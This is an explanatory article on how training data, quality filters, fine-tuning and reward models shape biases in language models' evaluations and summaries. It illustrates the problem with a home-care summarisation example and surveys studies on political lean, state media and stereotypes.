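# Training-data bias in language models' evaluations and summaries, and the gap from what affected people value

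## What is an evaluative output, and what does bias mean here?

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next piece. Organisations now use these models to score job applicants, mark students' work, rank options, compare other models' answers, and condense case files and public comments for officials who may never read the originals. An *evaluative output* is any model output that scores, ranks, recommends or describes something in a way that affects how people will value it. Research on bias in these outputs examines where the judgements come from and how far they differ from what the people affected would have said.

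### From predicting text to judging it

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the stages in which developers build a model. In *pretraining*, the first and largest stage, the model works through an immense collection of text, much of it from the internet, and a training algorithm adjusts the model whenever it predicts the next piece badly. This produces a *base model*, which can continue almost any document but has not been trained as an assistant. *Post-training* then shapes how the model responds. In one part, *supervised fine-tuning*, the model learns to imitate example answers. In another, developers reward outputs that people prefer and penalise the rest.

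Nobody can pay people to read every answer a model produces during training, so developers train a stand-in, the *reward model*. Raters see two answers to the same prompt and pick one, and the reward model (usually itself a converted language model) learns to give higher scores to the sort of answer they pick. *Reward Model Perspectives* (2025) gives the usual formula, which dates from 1952 and bears the names of Bradley and Terry. If $r(x,y)$ is the score for answer $y$ to prompt $x$, the probability that a rater prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ is

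$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}}$$

The score predicts that raters will prefer each of two equally scored responses half the time, and a response with a one-point lead about 73% of the time. *Expected Reward Prediction, with Applications to Model Routing* (2026) defines the score by reference to the particular raters who "generated the preference data".

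An *LLM judge* is a language model prompted or trained to evaluate texts, people or other models' outputs. It is typically given a rubric and an item to score. Judges are cheaper and faster than human graders. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) cites work by Zheng in which strong judges matched human preferences on general chat tasks more than 80% of the time. It also cites a study of two small judges whose scores were highly repeatable but only weakly related to those of a human panel. A judge can make the same error consistently. Researchers at the Notre Dame-IBM Tech Ethics Lab, for instance, found models that scored short answers lower than long ones of the same quality.

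### Why a summary is an evaluation

Every summary involves judgments about which facts to include, which to put first, and how to word them. Because a summary has no score, it is easy to mistake for plain description, and people then use it to make decisions.

*How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a customer's tablet review summarised by GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model from the early ChatGPT period. The customer liked the tablet's price, apps, custom home screens, speed, weight and looks, disliked its storage, battery and speakers, and was returning it. The summary kept the praise for the apps and customisation, left out the other praise, and kept most of the complaints. Every statement in the summary had a basis in the review, but the researchers' tone classifier labelled the review neutral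 and the summary negative.

Psychologists have known since the 1970s that such shifts can change decisions. *Framing Matters* (2026) describes the framing effect, which Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman made famous, in which people choose differently when the presentation changes but the facts do not. UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?* reports a later experiment by the same group as the tablet example. Seventy people read either original product reviews or model summaries of them. Those who read summaries said they would buy the product in 84% of cases, compared with 52% for those who read the originals. The researchers had picked summaries that drastically changed the tone, so the experiment shows how a slanted summary can affect a reader but provides little evidence about the average one. The models were also mostly small and are now old.

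### Three faults in one queue for home care

Suppose a council can pay for home care for only some of the people who ask. A caseworker writes up each request, a model summarises each file in a paragraph, and an officer ranks the requests from the summaries. Joan and Peter are both 81, and their files differ only in name and sex. Each has fallen twice since January, cannot get into the bath alone, and has a daughter who visits on Sundays. Each gave up singing in a choir when the walk to the bus became too much, and told the caseworker that losing the choir was the worst part. Leonard, another applicant, has more diagnoses than either, but he can manage the stairs and sees his neighbours every day.

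One possible fault is that the model treats like cases unequally. For example, it writes that Peter "has fallen twice and cannot bathe unaided" and that Joan "has had some falls but copes with her daughter's support". "Copes" is too vague for anyone to mark as false, but the officer ranks Peter higher.

Factual error is a separate matter from bias. If the model wrongly writes that Joan's daughter comes every day, an officer who believes it will reasonably move Joan down the list. Such errors need not be related to sex. If the model makes them as often in men's files as in women's, decisions get worse for everyone rather than for one group in particular.

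Now suppose every statement is true and the paragraphs on Joan and Peter are identical. Both mention falls, bathing and medication, but not the choir. Leonard, who has more diagnoses, ranks first. If Joan and Peter would have said that being shut in the house was their biggest problem, then the summaries give their needs different weights than they would. The disagreement may be about what is good for them or about how much each good should count.

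Fixing one of these faults can leave the others in place. The council could strip names and gendered words from the files before the model sees them. The model would then treat Joan and Peter alike, but it might treat both badly by describing each as "coping". The imaginary daily visits could remain, and the choir would still be missing. A fact-checker that compares each sentence with the file would catch the daily visits. It would probably accept "copes", and it could not catch the missing choir, because an omitted fact leaves no sentence to check. If the council instead told the model to report whatever the applicant says matters most, the choir would be included, but the model might describe it as isolation in Peter's case and as a lapsed hobby in Joan's.

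The case is invented, but researchers have compared summaries of real social-care records in a similar way, and studies do find the faults in different amounts in the same text. Lizarazo Jimenez, Claros and colleagues (2026), in *Patient-Centered Summarization Framework for AI Clinical Summarization*, asked ten patients and eight clinicians in Devon what a medical summary should contain. The patients wanted it to include their daily routines, sources of support, recent troubles and what gave their lives meaning. Clinicians then wrote reference summaries of recorded American consultations about atrial fibrillation, a heart-rhythm disorder. Two reviewers, who did not know which summaries were which, compared these with a language model's summaries on a scale from −5 (the clinicians' version far better) to +5 (the model's far better).

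The language model came close on completeness and fluency, scoring −0.6 on each. It scored −2.5 on correctness because it sometimes invented procedures and drugs, and −4.0 on patient-centredness. Consultations touched on an average of 3.6 of the patients' themes, but the model's summaries kept an average of 0.8, and nearly half kept none, even though the prompt asked for exactly that material. Removing the invented content would not have restored omitted themes, such as patients' routines. The researchers tested only small open models that a hospital can run locally, so the sizes of the gaps may not carry over to stronger models.

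### The swap test, and what counts as a like case

The standard way to test for unequal treatment is a *swap test*, which changes one attribute, such as gender or dialect, keeps the rest of the case fixed and compares the outputs. *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (2026) traces the idea to a 2004 field experiment in which Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent employers fictitious résumés under names that suggested different races and got substantially different reply rates.

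*EQUITRIAGE* (2026) audits models that sort emergency patients by urgency. It changed the patient's gender and first name while holding the complaint, vital signs, medical history, medications and allergies constant. It excluded cases such as pregnancy and prostate complaints, where changing the gender would change the medical case itself. It also tested versions that changed only the gender or only the name, to see which one a model responded to.

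However, names also hint at social class, which *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (2026) acknowledges its design cannot separate from race. The form of the question matters too. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) summarises a replication by Vohra and Ravikiran in which none of 36 planned comparisons between names remained significant after statistical correction, while switching between rating and ranking applicants produced effects comparable to the demographic ones.

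There is a deeper difficulty, which is that somebody has to decide which cases are alike. AlDahoul, Abdul Karim and Tan (2026), in *Need or Reputation?*, had models play a professor who could share a paper, a dataset or a CV with only one of two people. The two differed only in their country, and every pair appeared in both orders. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 tended to choose the person from the Global South; two small open models, Gemma 3n and Llama 3.1 8B, tended to choose the one from the Global North. (In a pilot with one request at a time, every model had approved everything, so the preference became visible only under scarcity.)

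The large models' preference mostly followed national income, and was strong for poor countries but weak or absent when the two countries were equally rich. People who think nationality should be irrelevant will call that unequal treatment, while those who think a researcher in a poor country has fewer other ways to get the paper will say the cases were never alike and the models gave weight to need. The swap test can show that the models' output changes with the country, but not whether that change is unfair.

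The council's swap test also misses faults that affect everyone equally. If the model leaves the choir out of both Joan's file and Peter's, the test shows no difference.

### Biased relative to whom?

In statistics, "bias" is a purely descriptive term for a systematic difference between an estimate and a standard. In computing it has usually meant more than that. *From Bias to Positionality* (Murray-Rust, Giaccardi and colleagues, 2026) quotes the definition that Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum brought into the field, which says that biased systems "systematically and unfairly discriminate" against some people in favour of others. The word "unfairly" makes this partly a moral claim, so measurement alone cannot establish that a system is biased in this sense.

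*Multi-Test Nation Bias Benchmarking of LLMs with Explicit Unbiased Baselines* (2026) separates two standards that people often confuse, the world as it is and the world as it ought to be. Suppose the council's officers have for years given women fewer hours than men with the same needs. A model that accurately predicts the officers' awards is unbiased by the first standard but not by the second. Neuman (2026), in *Justice After Identity*, argues more generally that a charge of bias "presupposes a normative baseline", and complains that the word covers statistical error, discriminatory allocation and moral partiality, which do not share a cause or a remedy.

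Researchers often don't state the baseline. Ghosh and Wilson, whom Murray-Rust and colleagues cite, found that 82% of 189 papers on bias in AI gave no working definition of it. For general uses of language models, Murray-Rust and colleagues would rather drop the word "bias" and ask what position a model's text takes. They accept that the word works for decisions, where a law or a written criterion can provide the standard. A council's published eligibility rules can provide one, at least for unequal treatment, but they help less when the complaint is that the rules or the summaries give weight to the wrong things.

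The term *value gap* is more useful for that complaint. It means a systematic difference between the model's judgement and that of a named group of stakeholders on the same cases. *Stakeholders* are the people whose interests an evaluation affects, whether or not they use the model or were asked to rate its output. In the home-care case, they are the applicants and their families. The user runs the files through the model, and the decision-maker, sometimes the same person, is the officer who ranks the requests. The raters are the people who were paid to make the choices that trained the reward model, probably years earlier and without seeing any care files. A summary can please the raters, save the user time and satisfy the officer while leaving out what Joan cares about. Neuman observes that a system trained to win raters' approval is aligned with that procedure, "not necessarily with justice".

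So any measured gap depends on the *reference group*, the people whose judgements a researcher compares with the model's. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) shows that the choice of group can make a large difference. Narayanan had a language model, Qwen2.5-32B, rate 1,600 summaries of news articles for coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance. Three experts and five crowdworkers had already rated the same summaries on those qualities. The model's scores had correlations of 0.43 to 0.61 with the experts' scores and 0.03 to 0.07 with the crowdworkers', where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one.

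A single crowdworker's ratings correlated at about 0.62 with those of the other four. This *human baseline*, the level of agreement people reach with one another, shows that the crowdworkers had a consistent view of some kind and were not clicking at random. The experts' ratings predicted the crowdworkers' ratings no better than the model's did. The experts' ratings varied with the system that had written the summary, while the crowdworkers' varied with the article being summarized. The model's low agreement with the crowdworkers was not due to a lack of capability, because across versions from half a billion to 32 billion parameters, average agreement with the experts rose from 0.13 to 0.55 while agreement with the crowdworkers stayed near zero.

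Narayanan cannot say why the panels diverged, partly because the experts saw one another's first scores before a second round and the crowdworkers did not. The model would have seemed a decent judge to a researcher who had only the expert ratings, but useless to one who had only the crowdworkers' ratings. Both panels were also recruited to rate summaries. A council that checked its model against experienced care officers would learn how well it agrees with care officers, but would still have to ask the applicants.

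## What in the training data could skew a model's judgements?

When a model summarises Joan's care file, its wording depends partly on text that other people wrote for other purposes. Pretraining makes a model more likely to produce words that tended to follow similar words in its training data. Suppose articles about ageing more often describe women as coping with a daughter's help and men as needing services. "Copes" then becomes more likely in Joan's summary than in Peter's, even if no author argued that women need less care. Omissions can arise in the same way. If medical write-ups usually list diagnoses and rarely mention choirs, a typical summary will leave out the choir too.

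So it matters who wrote the corpus, what they tended to write, and which of their documents the developers kept.

### Who writes the text

Most developers use a crawl of the open web that overlaps at least partly with Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, according to *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026). The Allen Institute for AI publishes the training text of its Olmo models, so anyone can check how much comes from each source. In *Olmo 3* (2025), web pages make up 76% of the main pretraining mix, academic documents 14% and computer code 7%. Wikipedia and its sister site Wikibooks make up 0.04%.

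In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022) collected earlier findings on who wrote the sources that developers then valued most. Women and rural people were underrepresented among Wikipedia's editors. The researchers also examined OpenWebText, a collection of pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. They found that 1% of the sites supplied 75% of the documents, with the BBC and *The Guardian* at the top. In 2016, 71% of Reddit's users were male, 59% were between 18 and 29, and 43% identified as liberal against 19% as conservative.

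Language further narrows the range of sources in the training data. The Olmo 3 developers discarded every web page that their software did not identify as English. In languages with little text online, a single institution can supply a large share of that text. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) reports that state media makes up as much as 17.8% of web data in Uyghur.

Chinese has far more text, but a large share of its political text still comes from the state. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) searched the Chinese portion of CulturaX, an open corpus, for long passages that also appeared in news the government had scripted or curated. They found such passages in 3.1 million documents, which is 1.64% of the total and about 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents naming certain political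 leaders or institutions, the rate reached 24%. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so a developer who blocked those sites would miss most of the copied text.

Censorship also affects a corpus by keeping some views out of it. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) explains that its developers filter Russian-language pages by topic because Russian law suppresses opposing views on some subjects. A model trained on the unfiltered pages would learn from one opinion repeated many times, with no sign that the law had suppressed the others.

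### What the text says about people

A group can be scarce in a corpus and also badly portrayed where it does appear. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) searched 12 open corpora for African American Language, the rule-governed variety of English that many Black Americans speak. Excluding one corpus restricted to educational text, they found it in 0.007% to 0.18% of documents.

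Three native speakers of African American Language then read a sample from C4, a widely used web corpus. They judged that 51% of the texts with features of the dialect in C4's filtered version were unlikely to have been written by a native speaker. Some were companies' social media posts imitating the dialect. About 12% of the documents that a classifier had labelled as African American Language overlapped substantially with hip hop lyrics. The readers thought that 24.5% of the texts reinforced stereotypes, although they hardly agreed on which ones. The classifier was also unreliable, as the readers found features of the dialect in only 23% of the texts it scored as most likely to be in the dialect.

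The exact percentages are therefore uncertain, but a model that learns a dialect largely from lyrics, adverts and imitations will associate it with a narrow range of people and situations. Deas and colleagues did not test whether models then judge the dialect's speakers more harshly, but other researchers have.

### Which documents a quality filter keeps

Most of the web is spam, boilerplate and duplicates, which developers need to filter out. For its 2020 model GPT-3, OpenAI trained a classifier to tell reference texts from random web pages and used its scores to select pages. Gururangan and colleagues rebuilt the classifier, using Wikipedia, books and OpenWebText as the reference texts, and ran it on 910,000 articles from the newspapers of 1,410 American high schools.

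The filter scored an opinion piece wholly about Donald Trump and the presidential election 35 percentage points higher than one about food. Using "I", "we" or "you" lowered the score by 5 points, and doubling the length raised it by 9. Newspapers from larger schools in richer, more educated and more urban areas scored higher. The scores did not correspond to ratings of news sources' factual reliability or to literary prizes, so the filter was not simply detecting good writing.

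Developers have since changed the reference texts. Olmo 3's developers began with 252.6 billion web documents, which simple rules and the language check reduced to 38.8 billion and removing duplicates reduced to 9.7 billion. A classifier then scored the remaining documents for quality. Its positive examples were mostly instructions, questions and answers, including explanations from a Reddit forum and people's conversations with ChatGPT, and its negative examples were ordinary web text. A page now scores well if it resembles a helpful reply, whereas in 2020 it had to resemble an encyclopedia, a book or a news story.

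The developers sorted the pages into 24 topics, each with 20 quality tiers. They dropped the low tiers and repeated the best pages up to seven times. To set the balance between topics, they trained many tiny models on different mixtures and chose the mixture predicted to score best on a set of test tasks, which greatly increased the share of science, mathematics and software. The procedure doesn't penalise a page for being about the loss of one's choir, but the test tasks measure correct answers and working code, not how well a model represents what old people care about.

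Another popular method starts by having a language model grade sample pages for "educational" value from 0 to 5. A much smaller classifier learns to copy the grades and then scores the whole corpus. The best-known example is FineWeb-Edu, an English corpus whose standard has also been used for other languages. *Building High-Quality Datasets for Portuguese LLMs* (2025) describes translating its grading prompt into Portuguese, and *From Data to Device* (2026) describes a German classifier based on it.

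Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026), in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, tested how much a page's educational grade reflects its style. They had a model rewrite 100,000 web pages in Wikipedia's style without changing the information. Average scores rose on all three filters tested (from 1.19 to 1.49 on FineWeb-Edu's own), and between 5% and just over 7% of the pages went from rejected to accepted. The language model that had set the grading standard was partly at fault. On 100 documents, chosen because rewording had changed their scores so much, human graders gave marks 0.77 points lower than the model's. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) adds that such classifiers can rely on a document's length, and that they help mainly by removing the worst text.

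Of the 16 filters that Deas and colleagues tried, 13 were more likely to remove African American Language than mainstream white English. But two of the three exceptions used Wikipedia among their examples of good text, so an encyclopedic standard may not explain the difference. Most of the filters gave transcripts of ordinary conversation better scores than lyrics or tweets. Few such transcripts are online, so Deas and colleagues suspect that the choice of sources matters more than the filter.

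### The political lean of six training sets

Researchers need both the corpus and the model to see whether patterns in one reappear in the other. In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) chose Olmo 3 7B, Falcon2 11B and Pythia 12B, three open models whose pretraining sets do not overlap. For Olmo 3, they also had two post-training sets, one of example answers for supervised fine-tuning and one of paired better and worse answers for preference training.

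They drew uniform random samples from five of the sets and used all of the preference set. After they excluded code, mathematics and non-English text, about 1.4 million documents remained. Two language models, Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma4-31B, labelled each document left, right or neutral, and they used Gemma's label when the two models disagreed. "Neutral" covered everything without a clear lean, including pages with no political content.

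The last column below gives the correlation between the stances in each set and those of the model trained on it.

| Training set | Use | Left | Right | Left-to-right ratio | Correlation with model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3 | Olmo 3, main pretraining | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.77 | 0.92 |
| Dolmino 3 | Olmo 3, late pretraining | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.66 | 0.91 |
| RefinedWeb | Falcon2, pretraining | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.27 | 0.88 |
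| The Pile | Pythia, pretraining | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.55 | 0.66 (not significant) |
| Example answers | Olmo 3, fine-tuning | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.28 | 0.96 |
| Paired answers | Olmo 3, preference training | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.46 | 0.93 |

Politically slanted text was rare, averaging 5.4% of the pretraining documents and 2.5% of the post-training ones. Left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones in every set.

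For the correlations, Ceron and colleagues compared positions on eight policy issues, including welfare, migration and the environment. They took 239 statements from European voting-advice websites, put each to the models in 72 wordings and sampled 30 answers per wording. Another language model, GPT-5.4 mini, judged whether training documents supported or opposed each policy. If $S$ documents support it and $O$ oppose it, the set's stance is

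$$\frac{S-O}{S+O}$$

so 70 in favour and 30 against would give 0.4. The average correlation over seven pairings of a model with a training set was 0.88. (The paired answers count twice, because the researchers compared them with two versions of Olmo 3.)

That number is weaker evidence than it looks. Each correlation rests on only eight points, one per issue, so the uncertainty is wide, with a 95% interval for Falcon2 of 0.46 to 0.98. Five of the seven pairings involve versions of a single model. The choice of issues also raises the correlations. The left-wing position is to support some of them, such as expanding welfare, and to oppose others, such as restricting migration. Any two left-leaning sources will therefore tend to show high support for the same issues and low support for the rest, and will correlate strongly even if they don't agree in any finer detail.

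The four pretraining sets correlate with one another at 0.96 on average, so a model's stances would probably match a corpus it had never seen almost as well as the one it trained on. This weakens the case that each model absorbed its stances from its own corpus. Ceron and colleagues infer from the same figure that filtering has only a limited effect on a corpus's broad political direction, though it changes the strength of some stances.

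The classifier's labels contain errors too. On a test set of news articles labelled by people, it identified 59% of the left-leaning articles and 75% of the right-leaning ones, so it may have undercounted the left. It also labelled 14% of the neutral articles as political. That error rate must be lower on ordinary web pages, because the classifier labelled only about 5% of them political, but even a few mislabelled neutral pages per hundred could make up much of that 5%. A second test, on documents from Dolma, could not measure this error because it included no neutral documents. The researchers also counted documents from left- and right-leaning news outlets and found the same tilt, but only among documents that the classifier had already labelled left or right.

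The leftward tilt is fairly believable, since it appears in all six sets and the classifier's misses would tend to hide it. Its link to the models is still only an association, as Ceron and colleagues say, and showing cause would require changing the training text.

### Changing the text and watching the model

Feng, Park and colleagues (2023), in *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, continued pretraining copies of two small models, RoBERTa and GPT-2, both now long obsolete. They trained each copy on one of six corpora of left-leaning, centrist or right-leaning text from either Reddit or news sites. They then scored the models on the Political Compass, a questionnaire of 62 statements with a social and an economic scale, each running from −10 to 10. Left-leaning text generally moved models left, and right-leaning text moved them right. Most shifts were small, but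 the largest they highlight was RoBERTa's move from 2.97 to −3.03 on the social scale after training on left-leaning Reddit posts.

They also trained versions of RoBERTa to detect hate speech and misinformation. Overall accuracy was about the same whichever partisan text a version had been trained on, so a developer who checked only that score would have missed that performance varied significantly with the group the hate speech targeted and the outlet that published the claim.

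Waight and colleagues ran a larger version with Llama 2 13b, a 2023 model from Meta trained on little Chinese text. They gave copies of it extra pretraining on government-scripted news, on other state-controlled news matched by topic and date, or on random Chinese web text, then gave every copy ordinary post-training in English. When asked about Chinese politics in Chinese, the copy trained on 6,400 scripted articles gave an answer more favourable to the government than the original model's almost 80% of the time. The other two corpora had weaker effects in the same direction. Since the matched news covered the same topics, the difference shows that the wording of the coverage had an effect beyond its subject. Asked in Chinese whether China is an autocracy, the original model answered that it is, while the copy trained on 64,000 scripted articles answered that China is a democracy. The researchers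 repeated the experiment with the newer Llama 3.1.

The most recent experiment, *User Attributes and Political Ideology Shape LLM Receptiveness in Online Political Debates* (Elbouanani, Taleb and colleagues, 2026), comes closest to testing judgement. It had simulated users argue with models over five turns and recorded how often the models accepted or amplified their arguments. Users with different politics defended the same position for different reasons. For example, a left-wing user might oppose a tax rise because it burdens workers, while a right-wing user might oppose it as state overreach. Across four open models, arguments from left-wing users were accepted 13.6 percentage points more often than arguments from right-wing users defending the same position.

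Elbouanani and colleagues then trained copies of two Qwen3 models on either Wikipedia or Grokipedia, the encyclopedia Elon Musk's xAI generates with its Grok model, with the same 52,304 article subjects in both. In the 8-billion-parameter model, the left-wing advantage was 13.1 points after training on Wikipedia and −1.2 after training on Grokipedia. In the 32-billion-parameter model, it was 8.6 and 0.1. Some of the original advantage might have come from the left-wing arguments being better, but that cannot explain why it disappeared when only the training text changed. However, the encyclopedias differ in style and authorship as well as politics, so the experiment does not show which difference caused the change.

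Together these experiments establish that training text can change a model's opinions and its treatment of other people's arguments. They are weaker evidence of how much of an existing model's slant came from its corpus, because the researchers trained finished models further on concentrated text of one kind, whereas a developer mixes everything together from the start. Waight and colleagues explain that training many models from scratch on different mixtures would cost too much. The experiments also concern politics, and none tested whether changing how often a corpus mentions old people's social lives would bring the choir back into the summary.

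### What outsiders cannot see

The companies behind the leading commercial models do not publish their training data. Deas and colleagues could not examine the training text for GPT-4o or Llama 3, although anyone can download Llama 3's weights. Outsiders therefore do not know the proportions of different sources, how the developers filtered them, or how many times they repeated the documents they favoured.

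Waight and colleagues found indirect evidence of what commercial models' training data contains. They gave the models the first ten words of phrases distinctive of Chinese state-coordinated media, and the models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases exactly. The phrases were therefore very likely in the training data, but the test does not measure how much such text there was or what effect it had.

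They also asked GPT-3.5 the same political questions in Chinese and English. Human readers who did not know which answer was which judged the Chinese one more favourable to China's government 75.3% of the time, compared with about half the time for questions not about China. Across 37 countries, each home to most speakers of its language, models gave more pro-government answers in the local language where the press was less free. When the paper appeared in May 2026, the researchers repeated the memory test and both language comparisons on the newest models and found the same patterns.

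Such results are consistent with bias from the training corpus, but other causes could contribute. *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators* points out that a developer's home region affects its training data, the languages it supports and its rules for moderating answers. A closed model's answers alone cannot show whether a slant came from the web crawl, the data filtering or something the developer did afterwards.

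## Which stage of training produces the bias?

Open models make it easier to separate these causes because some of their developers publish *checkpoints*, copies of the model saved partway through training. Researchers can test a model before and after each stage, or repeat one stage with different data while keeping the rest the same. Researchers using these methods disagree about whether the bias comes from pretraining, supervised fine-tuning, training on preferences, or all three.

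The stage that produces the bias affects what anyone can do about it. A council could perhaps pay a supplier to fine-tune a model on better care summaries, but it could not afford a new pretraining run. If the word "copes" in Joan's summary comes from pretraining and later training cannot remove it, the council can only choose among other people's base models.

### Stereotypes appear early in pretraining

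In *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested more than 780 checkpoints on pairs of sentences that differ in a descriptive word, such as one saying that Italy is full of lazy people and one saying that it is full of diligent people. The bias score is the share of pairs in which the model gives the stereotyped sentence the higher probability, so 50% means no bias. In the 1-billion-parameter version of Olmo 2, the score rose most sharply in the first 7% of pretraining, while the model was learning basic language skills, and changed little through the rest of training.

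The researchers also counted how often the words in each pair appeared together in the training text. Where the stereotyped wording was more common, the model tended to favour it. This correlation was absent before training, significant by step 2,000, and still present after post-training. Post-training changed the strength of some preferences. For example, stereotypes about professions grew 14% stronger in Olmo 2 and 9% weaker in Llama 3.2. But gender stereotypes remained the strongest and racial ones the weakest in all three model families compared before and after post-training.

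Researchers scrambled the words that named a group, which weakened the model's stereotyped preference. They then restored the model's internal activity at one point and measured how much of the preference came back. Activity copied from the base model into its post-trained version restored the preference about as well as the post-trained version's own activity did, and copying in the other direction worked similarly. Post-training therefore seems to leave the internal basis of these stereotypes mostly intact.

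Yahia and colleagues conclude that effective correction has to happen during pretraining, but their results suggest that this would be hard. They compared 25 models that differed only in their pretraining data, and most had similar patterns of bias. Removing Reddit posts moved gender scores closer to 50% on both benchmarks, but moved race scores in opposite directions. Among ten other models that differed only in their random starting conditions, scores for stereotypes about physical appearance varied by 19 points, although overall scores varied by only 4. An improvement in one category after a change to the corpus could therefore easily be due to chance.

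A cleaner way to test pretraining is to change its data and then give every model identical post-training. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) did this with text about AI. After post-training, a model whose pretraining included extra discussion of well-behaved AI gave misaligned answers to 9% of test questions, compared with 34% for a model trained on the unaltered corpus. So the effects of different pretraining text can persist through identical post-training. But a model trained on extra discussion of *badly* behaved AI also ended up better aligned than the one trained on the unaltered corpus, so imitation alone doesn't explain the effect.

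### Swapping the fine-tuning data

In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) used a comparison they call cross-tuning, which avoids the expense of pretraining new models. They took two base models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, and the two sets of example answers that developers had used to fine-tune them, Tulu-2 and Flan. They trained each base model on each set three times, with different random seeds. Models that share a base should have similar biases if pretraining determines those biases, while models that share a set of example answers should be similar if fine-tuning does.

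They measured 32 *cognitive biases*, departures from consistent reasoning that psychologists have mostly studied in people. To test for one of these, anchoring, they first asked the model whether it intended to allocate more than 74% of a budget, then asked what share it would allocate. A biased model picks a higher share than it would have without the first question. They compared the model's answers to the neutral and loaded versions of the question and scored the difference from −1 to 1.

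Each model's 32 scores place it at a point in a 32-dimensional space. Itzhak and colleagues grouped the points by base model and then by fine-tuning data, and checked which grouping separated them better. On one standard measure, where 1 means perfectly separate groups and 0 means no separation, grouping by base model scored 0.104, grouping by fine-tuning data 0.028, and random grouping 0.014. The base model was the better predictor of the scores, but 0.104 is close to zero, so the groups overlapped a lot. With a finer breakdown of the same tests, the fine-tuning data also had a significant effect, about half the size of the base model's (0.034 against 0.066).

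OLMo and T5 differ in architecture as well as training data, so "pretraining" here covers more than the corpus. The researchers also used a fine-tuning method that trains only a small set of added weights, which may have limited how much the example answers could change a model. They partly addressed this concern by finding the same pattern in versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that others had fully fine-tuned.

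Belief bias is the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable. On one test of it, OLMo scored 0.04 before its usual fine-tuning and −0.32 after, while T5 scored −0.03 before and 0.50 after. Most of the cross-tuned models scored in the same direction as their base model had after its usual fine-tuning. The bias therefore became visible only during fine-tuning, but its direction depended largely on the base model. Itzhak and colleagues attribute this to a "latent" bias that forms in pretraining and emerges in fine-tuning, but their causal model assumes this latent bias, and they did not measure it directly.

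### The values a reward model starts with

A reward model is usually a converted language model, so it could carry over preferences that no rater expressed. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* with questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Because the answer is a single word, a researcher can submit every token in the model's vocabulary (the tens of thousands of words and word pieces from which it builds text) and see which ones score highest.

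In an earlier study, members of the same group ran that search on two reward models that one developer had trained on the same preference data. The one built on Google's Gemma scored variations of "Love" highest, and the one built on Meta's Llama scored variations of "Freedom" highest. For the new study, they wrote 54 versions of the question, half about the best thing and half about the worst, and put them to ten leading reward models, four built on Gemma and six on Llama. To save computation, they ran the main comparison on words from two dictionaries that psychologists had compiled instead of the whole vocabulary. One dictionary sorts words into *agency*, which concerns individual achievement ("success", "skills"), and *communion*, which concerns relationships ("love", "friends").

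When the question was about the best thing, Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based models did, and Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. The pattern reversed for questions about the worst thing. The effect was medium-sized, with averages about 0.4 standard deviations apart (Cohen's *d* of 0.40 to 0.43). In the second dictionary, which covers moral concerns, Llama-based models favoured words about authority and fairness on the best-thing questions, while Gemma-based models favoured words about care, loyalty and sanctity.

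These leanings are relative, since even the Llama-based models had more communion words than agency words among their ten top-scoring tokens across the whole vocabulary. They averaged 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words, while the Gemma-based models averaged five communion words and no agency words. Model size also complicates the comparison, because three of the four Gemma-based models have 27 billion parameters and none of the Llama-based ones has more than 8 billion.

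Christian and colleagues therefore examined earlier stages of training. They compared the probabilities that small versions of Gemma 2 and Llama 3.2 gave to 82 agency and communion nouns as answers. The same split appeared in both the instruction-tuned and the purely pretrained versions.

### The reward implied by two models

They also worked out what reward would turn one of these models into the other. When developers train a model against a reward, they usually penalise it for straying too far from its starting point. The ideal result is the model with the highest average reward after subtracting that penalty, and it has an exact formula. Let $\pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)$ be the probability that the starting model gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$, and let $r(x,y)$ be the reward. The trained model's probability is then

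$$\pi_r(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z_x}\,\pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)\,e^{\beta r(x,y)}$$

Here $\beta$ sets how much the reward counts relative to the penalty, and $Z_x$ rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. Training multiplies each answer's probability by an amount that grows with its reward.

The formula also works backwards. Take any two models, $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$, and treat the second as if someone had trained it from the first. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward that would have done it:

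$$r(x,y) = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{\pi_2(y \mid x)}{\pi_1(y \mid x)} + c(x)$$

The term $c(x)$ is the same for every answer to a given prompt, so it doesn't affect their ranking. Suppose the first model answers "Freedom" 10% of the time and "Love" 60% of the time, and the second answers "Freedom" 40% of the time and "Love" 30%. The log-ratio is 1.39 for "Freedom" and −0.69 for "Love". The second model behaves as if a trainer had started with the first and rewarded "Freedom" more than "Love".

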